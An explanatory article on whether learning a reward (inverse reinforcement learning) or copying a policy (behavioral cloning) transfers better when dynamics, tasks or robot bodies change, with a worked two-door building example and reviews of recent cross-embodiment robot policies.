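# Inferring rewards versus copying policies when the environment changes

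## What is learned from a demonstration, and what can change afterwards

In imitation learning, a machine learning system acquires a skill from examples, usually recordings of a person or an existing controller performing it. This helps when a score for good behavior is hard to write down, or when trial and error would be slow or dangerous. The two main methods are behavioral cloning (BC) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). BC fits a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, directly to the recordings. IRL uses the recordings to fit a reward function, which scores situations or actions by how well they serve the task, and the system then finds a policy that maximizes that score.

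If the environment stays the same as in the demonstrations, it can matter little whether the learner infers a reward or copies a policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an error bound for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on the order of d/n, where d is the number of features in the reward and n is the number of demonstrations. An earlier analysis of behavioral cloning (BC) reached the same rate. The two bounds match when the environment has no randomness and the learner's model is flexible enough to represent the demonstrator, but otherwise they generally differ. If the environment changes after the demonstrations are recorded, for example because someone locks a door, a road floods, or a robot gets a longer arm, a copied policy and an inferred reward can lead to quite different behavior.

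### A building with two doors

Both methods usually model the learner's situation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step. For example, an agent in a small building starts at point S. The left door leads to room A, which is one step from the goal G. The right door leads to room B, then to room C, then to G. The agent may also wait where it is.

The *state* is everything about the present that matters for what happens next, which here is just the agent's location. An *action* is a move available to the agent in that state. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this building, every move has one certain result. The *reward* is 1 for reaching G, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each available action.

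Rewards that come sooner count for more. The *discount*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so that the total for one run, the discounted return, is

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the first action, r₁ the reward from the second, and so on. The *value* of a policy at a state is the return to expect, on average, from starting in that state and following the policy from then on.

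The discount factor is 0.9. The left route gives a reward of 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, so its return is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The right route gives the reward of 1 on the third action, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. Waiting once and then going left also returns 0.81, and waiting forever returns 0. The best policy is therefore to go left immediately, which the demonstrator always does.

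Later someone locks the left door, so pushing it leaves the agent at S. This changes only one entry in the dynamics, and the goal, the reward and the rooms stay the same. The right route is still worth 0.81, which is now the best return available.

### Copying the policy

Behavioral cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, describe four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (often a neural network), choose a loss that measures how far the predicted actions are from the demonstrated ones, and adjust the policy to minimize that loss. Minimizing one common loss is equivalent to maximizing the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, where π(a | s) is the probability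 that the policy gives to action a in state s. The policy therefore learns to give high probability to the demonstrator's actions.

In the building, the recordings contain two kinds of state-action pair, "left" at S and "go on" at A, and the cloned policy reproduces both. The recordings contain no data for B and C, so the clone's actions there depend on how the network happens to generalize.

The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning appears even when the environment stays the same. A small error takes the learner slightly off the demonstrated path, where its predictions are worse, so it drifts further away. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner visits is usually called covariate shift. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), published by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in 2011, reduces it by letting the learner act, asking the expert for the right action in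 every state the learner reached, and retraining on the enlarged data. This requires an expert who is available to label new states, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for predicting how people travel, notes that historical travel records rarely permit it.

The locked door is a different problem from covariate shift. The agent is still at S, the best-covered state in the dataset, but the recorded action is now wrong there. More recordings from the old building would only make the clone more likely to push the left door.

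### Inferring the reward

Reinforcement learning derives behavior from a reward, by planning or by trial and error. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined IRL as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Given the states, the actions, usually the dynamics, and a set of demonstrations, the learner looks for the reward that best explains what the demonstrator did. It rarely finds only one, since many rewards fit the same behavior.

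*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a loop that most methods follow. The learner guesses a reward, finds the best policy for it by solving the decision problem, measures how far that policy departs from the recordings, adjusts the guess, and repeats until the gap is small. Suppose the first guess in the building is a reward for entering B. The best policy under that guess goes right, but the recordings go left, so the learner lowers the score of B and raises the score of something on the left route. IRL takes a lot of computation because each round requires solving a whole planning problem.

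Many methods keep the search manageable by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … , so that the learner has to find only the weights. Each φ measures one aspect of a situation, such as speed or distance from the curb, and its weight w sets how much that aspect counts. In an early application that Arora and Doshi describe, IRL recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, and reinforcement learning used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers.

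BC needs only recordings, not the dynamics or the reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that IRL assumes the agent can interact with the environment after learning the reward, because it still has to find a policy that does well under that reward.

IRL also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses, since nothing else connects the recorded actions to a reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three common ones:

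- *Optimality.* The demonstrator always takes a best action.
- *Boltzmann rationality.* The demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how sharply the demonstrator favors better actions.
- *Maximal causal entropy.* The demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Papers often call such a demonstrator entropy-regularized.

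Under both Boltzmann rationality and the entropy bonus, better actions are more probable, but worse ones still happen. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) treat the entropy bonus as a model of a demonstrator with limited rationality.

In the building, at S with both doors open, going left has a Q of 0.9, while going right and waiting each have a Q of 0.81. An optimal demonstrator always goes left. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 goes left about 55% of the time and takes each of the other actions about 22% of the time. With β = 50, it goes left 98% of the time. From the optimal demonstrator, a learner can infer only that left is at least as good as the alternatives. From the Boltzmann demonstrator, a learner can also infer how much better left is, because the frequency of errors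 depends on the difference in Q. Dividing the logarithm of 55/22 by β = 10 gives roughly 0.09, the difference between 0.9 and 0.81.

The calculation works only with the right β. A learner that assumed β = 5 would infer a gap twice as large as the real one. Skalse and Abate stress that real people fit none of the three models exactly, and that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. The size of the resulting error depends on the case, though in some theoretical analyses it is fairly limited. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an entropy-regularized expert whose β the learner knows, and show that a wrong value adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model.

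### Four kinds of change

Any part of a decision problem can differ between the demonstration and later use. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, illustrates this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The positions its body can take, the torques at its joints, the reward, the physics or its starting posture may change. For learning from demonstrations, it is convenient to group these changes into a new starting point, new dynamics, a new task and a new embodiment (a body with its own shape, sensors and available actions).

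**A new starting point.** Suppose a commuter who knows the way home from the office has to get home from the dentist instead. In principle this is the mildest change, because the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so a policy that is right in every state needs no change. However, a cloned policy is only reliable in states like the recorded ones, so it needs either demonstrations that pass through the new streets or some luck in generalizing to them. To use a learned reward, the agent needs sensible scores for the new streets and a planner with a map. Gammelli and colleagues use a similar case, in which a robot learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A clone that has learned to turn right at a certain intersection may fail at one the expert never visited, whereas a reward that favors high speed limits and few stop signs applies there too.

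**New dynamics.** A driver sets out on a familiar road after a night of frost, and the brakes take much longer to stop the car. The correct action has changed in familiar states, so a copied policy needs either demonstrations on ice or some correction for the effects of ice. The driver's reward (arrive, stay on the road) can stay the same, but the learner must re-optimize for it by planning or training a new policy, which requires a model of ice or safe practice on it. The inferred reward must also be correct, and recordings from dry roads may not show whether the demonstrator cared about staying in lane or only about holding the wheel in a certain position.

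**A new task.** Suppose a cook has demonstrated tomato soup, and the guests now want a salad. A policy cloned from the demonstration will still make soup, and so will a learner that optimizes the inferred soup reward, however well it does so, because the reward itself has changed. To handle new tasks, a policy needs the task as one of its inputs, and demonstrations of enough different tasks to learn how to use that input. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) writes robot policies in this form, with a context variable that may hold a verbal instruction, a picture of the goal or a description of the robot's body. An inferred reward needs parts that still apply when the task changes, such as keeping the knife away from fingers, which matters for both soup and salad. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* similarly suggests reusing a reward for road type or safety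 to plan routes to a new destination.

**A new embodiment.** A parent takes a cup down from a high shelf, and a small child who wants to do the same has to fetch a stool. Copying the parent's arm movements won't get the child the cup, so a policy needs either a translation between the two bodies' states and actions or training on many bodies. A reward needs to refer to something both bodies can affect, such as where the cup ends up. A reward based on the parent's shoulder angle would be no better than the copied movement. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a three-link and a four-link robot arm that have different states and actions but share a reward that depends on the position of the end of the arm. Even with such a reward, the learner has to work out how to move the new body, which nearly always has different dynamics.

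The boundaries between these kinds of change depend partly on how the state is defined. If the agent in the building perceives only its location, the locked door is a change in dynamics. If the state also includes a lamp that shows whether the door is locked, the dynamics are unchanged and the agent is in a state that no demonstration covered. The clone has the same problem either way, because its recordings include no locked door.

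### Regret, and what "transfers" means

Comparing the methods requires a measure of success after the change. Arora and Doshi use the difference in value between the learned policy and the right one, calculated with the true reward. They reject comparing the learned reward directly with the true one, because quite different numbers can lead to the same choices (doubling every reward changes no decision). Counting the states in which the learned policy agrees with the right one is also inadequate, because a mistake in one state can make the agent fail. An agent that acts perfectly in A, B and C but waits forever at S never reaches the goal.

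That difference is the *regret* of a policy. For a policy π in an environment with dynamics P,

regret(π, P) = value of the best policy under P − value of π under P

where both values use the true reward. With the left door open, the cloned policy in the building has a regret of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Once the door is locked, it pushes forever and earns nothing, so its regret is 0.81 − 0 = 0.81. The comparison is with the best that the changed building allows, and the 0.9 that the demonstrator used to earn no longer comes into it. An agent that had the true reward and re-optimized it would go right, with a regret of 0.

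A learned reward *transfers* to new dynamics if re-optimizing it there produces a policy with little or no regret. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the regret is at most ε under every member of the set, and exactly transferable if ε is 0. They allow this tolerance because a finite number of demonstrations never determines a reward perfectly. Villin and colleagues likewise judge a reward by its worst-case regret across all the dynamics they consider. Both papers count the entropy bonus as part of the value, so their regret figures don't measure lost reward alone.

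Regret also applies to a cloned policy, which is run unchanged in the new environment. Across the open and locked versions of the building, the clone's worst-case regret is 0.81, while re-optimizing the true reward gives 0. Always going right has a regret of 0.09 in the open building and 0 in the locked one, so its worst case is much better than the clone's, though no demonstrator showed this behavior. A policy that also took the lamp as input could reach 0 in both buildings if its training data included someone turning right when the door was locked.

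## The case for inferring the reward

Advocates of IRL think the building with the locked door is a typical case, where the copied policy fails but the true reward still leads to the goal. Their best-known statement is that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, attributes the phrase to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

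### Where the claim comes from

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem of IRL in 1998. He thought scientists could use it to infer the rewards that drive people and animals, which nobody can observe directly, and that a machine could infer its teacher's reward to help it learn a skill. He also argued that a reward carries over to new conditions better than the observed policy does. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, he and Ng described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing one of them.

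Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward is the best definition of a task, and they conclude only that learning the reward seems a natural approach. The Gradient's article uses the same phrase but doesn't mention that it is a presupposition, so a working assumption reads like an established fact.

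### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The goal stays fixed while circumstances vary.
2. A policy mixes the goal with the circumstances.
3. A reward is often simpler than the policy it produces.
4. A learner that has the reward can plan again when circumstances change.

A driver's goal stays the same from one highway trip to the next, but the traffic changes. Abbeel and Ng describe that goal as a trade-off among a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A car that replayed a recorded path would soon hit something. A cloned policy does better because it reacts to the other cars, but it copies how the demonstrator reacted in a particular car on a particular road.

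The formula for Q, the return from taking an action and then acting optimally, explains why a policy is a mixture:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average value of the next state, given the dynamics)

An action's Q depends on both the reward r, which specifies the goal, and the dynamics, which describe the circumstances. A policy records only which action has the highest Q. For example, "go left at S" does not record how much of the choice was due to the goal at G and how much to the short route through A. When the dynamics change, the policy alone is not enough to work out the new best action. A learner that kept the reward separately can recalculate Q with the new dynamics.

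Abbeel and Ng tested a case where the reward is much simpler than the policy. Their simulated grid has 128 × 128 squares, so a policy has to specify an action for each of 16,384 squares. The reward has only 64 weights, one for each block of 16 × 16 squares, and about nine in ten of those are zero. Their learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations, far fewer than three simple copying rules needed. But the comparison favored IRL, because they gave their learner the 64 blocks and an exact planner for the grid. Two of the copying rules used a single action rule for each block and could never have matched the expert. They also trained and tested on the same grid, so the result supports the claim that rewards are "succinct" but not that they are "transferable".

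Rewards aren't always simpler than policies. A reward could value every square of a grid differently and still have "always go north" as its best policy. Some tasks can't be written as a reward on states and actions. Suppose a corridor has two sections, and the task is to pick either side and keep to it through both. Any reward that makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal must make left and right equally good in each section, so switching sides halfway is optimal too. Adding the chosen side to the state solves the problem, but the designer has to know in advance what the state should include.

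### Planning again with the door locked

An agent with the true reward can plan backwards from the goal. In A and C, which are one step from G, going on earns 1. B is one step further away, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The lock changes none of these values. At S, the agent compares three actions:

| Action at S | Left door open | Left door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |
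| Go right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Wait | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |

Pushing the locked door leaves the agent at S, so it is worth as much as waiting. Going right is now best and earns the agent 0.81, while the clone earns 0.

The agent must still learn about the lock, because if it plans with the old dynamics, it calculates 0.9 for going left and pushes forever, like the clone. If it notices after one push that it hasn't moved and corrects its model, it goes right on the second action and earns 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, a regret of 0.081. The clone also remains in S after its first push, but it pushes again because its policy always chooses left there.

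### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng's method, apprenticeship learning, was an early way to turn this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Like many IRL methods, it writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, here k known features with unknown weights w. For any policy π, the *feature expectations* μ(π) are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations:

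value of π = w · μ(π)

The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations. It then runs a loop:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward with those weights, add it to the list, calculate its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

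When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert under the true reward, to within ε. The learner doesn't need to know the true reward, because two policies with nearly equal feature expectations earn nearly equal returns under every set of weights of bounded size, including the right one. The designer can test the policies on the list and pick one, or have the agent choose among them at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

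Suppose the building has one feature for entering each of A, B, C and G. The expert enters A on the first action and G on the second, so its feature expectations are 1 for A, 0.9 for G, and 0 for B and C. If the loop starts with a policy of waiting forever, whose feature expectations are all 0, the weights that separate the two policies most are about 0.74 on A and 0.67 on G. The best policy for those weights goes left immediately, which matches the expert exactly, so the loop stops.

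The learned policy is perfect, but the learned reward is wrong, because it values passing through A more than reaching G. If someone locks the left door, the error does no harm, because the agent can't enter A and goes right to reach G. If someone instead locks the door between A and G, an agent with the true reward goes right and earns 0.81. Under the learned reward, entering A is worth 0.74 and going right is worth 0.81 × 0.67 ≈ 0.54, so the agent goes left, gets stuck in A and earns none of the true reward.

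Abbeel and Ng state this limit. Their guarantee depends on matching the expert's feature expectations, not on recovering the reward, and it applies to the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. They drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and judged qualitatively that the learner reproduced all five in the same environment. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for a careful driver, +0.23 for one who tried to hit as many cars as possible, and +0.01 for one who kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. These weights make sense, although the theory does not guarantee this.

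### What the argument assumes

The premises describe an agent that already has the right reward. A learner that has only demonstrations needs four further things to be true.

The first is that it can recover the reward, or at least one that leads to the same choices in the new environment. The demonstrations may fit many rewards, as they did in the building. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any expert, because it makes every policy optimal (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*). Recovery can also fail if the features leave out something the demonstrator cares about, or if the learner misjudges how the demonstrator chooses, as it did with the wrong β.

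The demonstrator must also want the same thing in the new circumstances. Suppose the demonstrator walked to G for the coffee machine there, and a machine next to S makes slightly worse coffee. With the left door locked, the demonstrator might settle for the worse coffee. An agent that has learned "reach G" would take the long way around, and no calculation with that reward would reveal the mistake. A reward that included the quality of the coffee and the length of the walk would still be correct, so whether the assumption holds depends partly on how deep a goal the learner infers.

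The learner also needs a model of the new environment or a safe way to practice in it. In the building, the learner wastes one step finding the lock, but the driver on the icy road may not get a second attempt. Abbeel and Ng assume a reinforcement learning algorithm that can solve the environment for any reward. This assumption fails when mistakes are dangerous or irreversible, when the simulator differs from the real world, or when planning takes too much computation.

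Finally, the optimizer must not exploit errors in the reward. Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives 0.105 for every step spent waiting in C, a room no demonstrator ever entered. Waiting in C forever is then worth 0.105 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.05, slightly more than the 1 for going on to G. With the left door open, the error has no effect, because from S, going to C to wait is worth 0.81 × 1.05 ≈ 0.85, less than the 0.9 for going left. Once the left door is locked, waiting in C becomes the best plan under the learned reward, so the agent stays there forever.

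Zhao and colleagues prove that planning with an estimated reward loses little if the estimate gives nearly the right values along some near-optimal policy and never exceeds the true reward. The error in C breaks the second condition. Changing the environment also makes the first harder to meet, because the near-optimal policy in the locked building passes through B and C, where the learner has no recordings.

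### Who holds the view now

Recent advocates usually qualify the claim. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues call IRL more generalizable than BC, but also ill-posed. Zhao and colleagues go further, arguing in an appendix that IRL is more powerful than BC because of transfer, but their guarantee covers transfer only to environments similar enough to the original.

Other theorists set conditions on the demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough for an inferred reward to transfer to any dynamics, while demonstrations under one can support transfer to small changes. Villin and colleagues write that a reward can "in principle" transfer, and that the learner should choose the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates. They have in mind settings where changing the environment is easy and the expert's time is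 expensive, such as a robotics lab that can vary the mass or friction of the objects a human operator handles.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) starts from the same premise, that planning with the expert's reward in a new environment would produce the desired behavior. Even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy doesn't identify that reward, so the method plans with an average of the rewards that fit the policy.

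Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead want transferable rewards to predict how existing agents would behave if someone changed their environment. They warn that this has strict data coverage requirements, because a changed environment sends agents to states they rarely visited before. They therefore pool data from many agents that act in the same environment with different rewards, assuming that these rewards are all combinations of a few shared components. Data from agents that entered a room can then inform estimates of the reward for an agent that never did. The computation needed for planning grows with the number of components rather than the number of agents.

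## The case for copying behavior from many bodies and places

Researchers who train large robot policies think the clone failed at the locked door because all its demonstrations came from one building. They would keep copying, but from demonstrations recorded in many buildings and with many bodies. The strongest version of their argument is that a policy copied from sufficiently varied demonstrations already contains what good behavior has in common across them, so nobody needs to infer a reward.

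### What variety does for a copied policy

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the best route, and half the recordings were made with the building's left door open and half with it locked. If the clone's input also includes the lamp that shows whether the door is locked, the clone has a regret of 0 in both cases without using a reward or planning.

Variety helps even if the clone can't see the lamp. Its recordings at S then show left half the time and right half the time, so it learns to choose each with probability one half. When the door is locked, it may push a few times, but sooner or later it goes right. Its value v at S satisfies

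v = 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.9 × v

which gives v ≈ 0.74 and a regret of about 0.07. With the door open its regret is 0.045. The worst case was 0.81 for the clone trained in one building.

A copied policy can skip the planning step of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) if its inputs identify the current dynamics and task. The demonstrators have already worked out the right action for many combinations of the two, so the network only has to fit the pattern.

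This avoids some of the difficulties of IRL. It doesn't matter that many rewards fit the demonstrations, because the learner never chooses among them. It also has no optimizer to exploit an error such as the false reward for waiting in room C. And if some recordings show people settling for the nearer coffee machine when the left door is locked, the clone will go to that one too, even though nobody worked out how much they value good coffee.

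The drawback of copying behavior is that the network has to generalize to any situation that nobody demonstrated. Most of the recent evidence on how well large policies do this comes from robots that handle objects.

### One policy for many robots

Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, and then learns by behavioral cloning to output robot movements. Each training example pairs camera images o and an instruction l with the demonstrator's next H actions, and training raises the probability of those actions, π(a₁, …, a_H | o, l). The instruction identifies the task, although some researchers give the policy a single demonstration instead.

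Demonstrations from different robots are hard to pool because one arm may have six joints and another seven, so the same list of joint angles can't describe both. The usual solution is to describe what the end-effector (the gripper or hand) does. An action might be "move 5 cm forward and turn 10° clockwise", measured from the end-effector's current position and orientation. Each robot's software then finds joint angles that produce the movement.

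This approach began with Open X-Embodiment, a large collaboration that in 2023 published pooled datasets from many robots and policies trained on them. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) describes Open X-Embodiment's alignment of end-effectors as coarse. Later systems added components for each body, such as a learned label for the robot, a separate input module, or reserved slots in a long action vector. These components tie the policy to the robots it trained on, because a new robot needs new data or another learned module.

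π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, also predicts language. Given a general command, it first writes a short subtask, such as putting a necklace in a jewelry box, and then chooses its movements based on that text. It learns movements in two forms. One is a series of discrete tokens, which it predicts one after another like words. The other is a set of continuous values, which a small additional network produces by gradually turning random noise into a movement, a technique called flow matching.

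### People as another kind of robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether π0.5 could learn from people if the training treated a person as one more robot body. Data collectors wore cameras on their heads and wrists while repeating each task. Software tracked the 3D positions of 17 points on each hand. The team defined a human "end-effector" from the palm, middle finger and ring finger, and expressed its movement relative to its current pose, as they did for robots. They didn't estimate how far the hand was open, so the policy learned from robot data alone when to close its gripper.

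The human recordings totaled 14 hours across four tests. In each test, the team fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts human data showing the new situation and robot data showing the most similar task that robots had demonstrated. They used the same training objectives for both, with no extra term to make human and robot data look alike. For comparison, they trained another policy without the human data.

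| Test | Shown by robots | Shown only by people | Measure | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | Tidying in other homes | Tidying in the test kitchen | Success rate | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | Tidying in other homes | Tidying in the test home | Success rate | 25% | 50% |
| Bussing a table | Clearing trash and dinnerware | Clearing new objects, such as kitchen tools | Score for objects placed correctly | 53% | 63% |
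| Eggs | Placing eggs in cartons | Sorting eggs by color into two cartons | Sorting accuracy | 57% | 78% |

The egg test matters most to the argument because the task itself changed. The policy trained only on robot data could pick up eggs, but it distributed them between the cartons at random. With human data added, it placed four more eggs correctly on average. The robot learned a new sorting rule just by learning to predict what people's hands did next.

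Human data improved both the robot's choice of subtask and its movements. In the spice and dresser tests, the robot did worse when the team used human data for only one of these than for both. When the team used it only for choosing subtasks, the robot sometimes reached for a spice bottle already on the tray when told to pick one up.

The benefit of human data depended on earlier training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment from six starting points: the vision-language model with no robot training (0%), four models trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task for the type of robot in the tests, and the full π0.5, which had also learned from many other robots. Human data didn't help at 0% or 25%, but it produced significant gains at 75% and 100%, and larger gains after training on other robots. In the dresser test, it gave no benefit up to 50%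 and may have done some harm.

In the egg test, more varied pretraining did little for the policy that had no human data, because none of the robot demonstrations involved sorting. It did improve the policy's ability to learn sorting from people. This doesn't show that a varied policy already contains what it needs for a new task. Pretraining on a smaller share of the combinations presumably also meant less data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

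Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining leads the network to represent human and robot scenes in similar ways. In two-dimensional plots of the model's internal representations, human and robot data formed separate clusters without pretraining and overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. Performance rose along with the overlap, but that doesn't establish that the overlap caused the improvement.

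### A hundred times more human data

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) measured how much a policy improves when the amount of human data grows and the robot data stays fixed. The researchers had about 1,850 hours of first-person human video and 350 hours of robot data, some of it simulated. They pretrained policies on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the human video, keeping the number of training steps and the expected number of robot examples the same. They used both a vision-language-action model (VLA) and a world-action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as which actions to take. They then trained the policies further on demonstrations from the target robot and ran 240 trials per policy in a simulated kitchen.

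Using all of the human data instead of 1% raised the VLA's success rate from 38.3% to 43.8% and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%, which is 13 and 14 more successes per 240 trials. If the trials are independent, the standard error of each difference is about 4.5 points, so either gain alone could be due to chance. The evidence for a real gain is stronger because both models improved, and their success rates rose as their errors in predicting robot actions fell.

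The errors fell mainly for the change in the wrist's position. This error was 10% to 20% lower with the largest amount of human data than with the smallest, depending on the model and the robot. Errors in the wrist's rotation and the fingertips' poses showed no consistent improvement. Yuan and colleagues think that hand tracking from video is too imprecise for small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments once they touch an object. More recordings of people may therefore teach a robot where to move its hand but little about what to do with its fingers.

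Yuan and colleagues also found that policies pretrained with human video from one large dataset had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist-position error of policies pretrained on a mixture of similar size from several sources. This supports the emphasis on variety over volume, though they caution that the robot data also contributed to the gap.

In both studies, the training data included demonstrations from the robot used in testing. Kareer and colleagues mixed in robot data for the closest task, and Yuan and colleagues trained every policy on the target robot before testing it. The results support transfer to new places, objects and tasks, but they don't show that a policy can control a body missing from its training data.

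One reply is that such data only has to teach general skills that many later tasks can share. In the egg and dresser tests, a few hours of human recordings worked nearly as well as a comparable amount of new demonstrations on the target robot, but in the bussing test the robot's own demonstrations worked much better. The other reply is that some methods use no task demonstrations from the target robot.

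### Bodies without demonstrations

Several methods published in 2026 claim this kind of transfer, which researchers call zero-shot. Their developers disagree about what prevents it.

LAP (language-action pre-training) expresses robot actions as language, which gives different robots a shared way to describe what they do. Piseno and colleagues write that LAP transfers between grippers, but that these were all two-jaw grippers of the same color. In their view, this similarity avoids the main obstacle, which is that a new gripper looks different to the robot. Many robots have a camera on the wrist, where the gripper fills a large part of every image. A policy trained with one gripper comes to rely on its appearance and fails when a different gripper replaces it.

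**Cloak** hides the gripper from the policy. It uses the robot's known geometry to calculate which parts of the wrist image the gripper covers, and the network ignores those parts. During training, it randomly alters the outline of the hidden area so that the policy doesn't depend on one shape. On a new robot, software calculates where the policy's action would put the two tips of the original gripper, then finds joint angles that put two tips of the new robot there.

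Piseno and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on about 75,000 recordings of one arm with one gripper. They tested it on the same gripper, a gripper with a different color, shape and opening size, a different arm with its own gripper, and a five-fingered hand. Each score below is an average over 48 trials and includes partial credit for completed steps, so it is higher than a success rate would be.

| Robot | π0.5 without masking | LAP | Cloak |
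|---|---|---|---|
| Original gripper | 89.3% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| New gripper | 69.0% | 60.9% | 85.1% |
| New arm and gripper | 69.5% | 68.5% | 86.3% |
| Five-fingered hand | 54.4% | 60.2% | 81.8% |

Cloak lost little performance on any of the new bodies. Unmasked π0.5 used the same software to convert its movements, so the difference between the Cloak and unmasked π0.5 columns is good evidence that the camera view matters. The figures for LAP come from the developers of a competing method. The transfer was also easier because the new bodies only had to do what the old one did. The hand gripped with just its thumb and middle finger, and its camera mount placed them roughly where the gripper's jaws had appeared in the image. Although the fine-tuning data came from one gripper, the original π0.5 had already trained on many robots.

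*KITE* (Wang, Jin and Fang, 2026) is aimed at larger differences between hands. Wang, Jin and Fang argue that contact with the object should transfer, but the actions that produce it need not. One network copies the demonstrations by predicting, in a compressed form, where the robot should touch the object and from which direction. A second network converts those contacts into joint angles for a particular hand. It learns this from computer-generated poses of the hand, without any task demonstrations.

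The simulation tests covered four tasks: placing objects in a bin, pressing keys on a keyboard, using a pump bottle and turning a nut. The demonstrations came from a two-jaw gripper or a five-fingered hand, and the target bodies included hands with three, four and five fingers and a gripper paired with a separate stick. KITE averaged 86.4% success over 12 combinations of task and target body. The best alternative averaged 53.3% on the ten combinations it could handle. On a real five-fingered hand, KITE succeeded in 60% to 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. The conversion network had trained on the geometry of all these target hands, but when the team left one out and added it later, ten more hours of training on generated poses brought performance with that hand to about the same level as with the others.

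A policy that outputs only end-effector movements has no information about the elbow, which may hit a shelf even when the gripper moves correctly. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *EmbodiSteer*. They trained policies on 200 demonstrations per task by a floating gripper with no arm, then ran them on nine simulated arms with the same gripper and camera position. The policies succeeded 90.0% of the time without obstacles, but only 35.7% of the time with obstacles that the training data lacked.

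Their policy produces a movement by removing noise from a random one in small steps. After each step, EmbodiSteer converts the unfinished movement into joint angles for the actual arm, checks how close every part of the arm is to an obstacle, and adjusts the joints to move the arm away while changing the gripper's path as little as possible. This raised success with obstacles to 64.2% and reduced the collision rate from 57.6% to 11.5%. In tests with obstacles on two real arms, the number of successes rose from 25 to 47 out of 60 trials.

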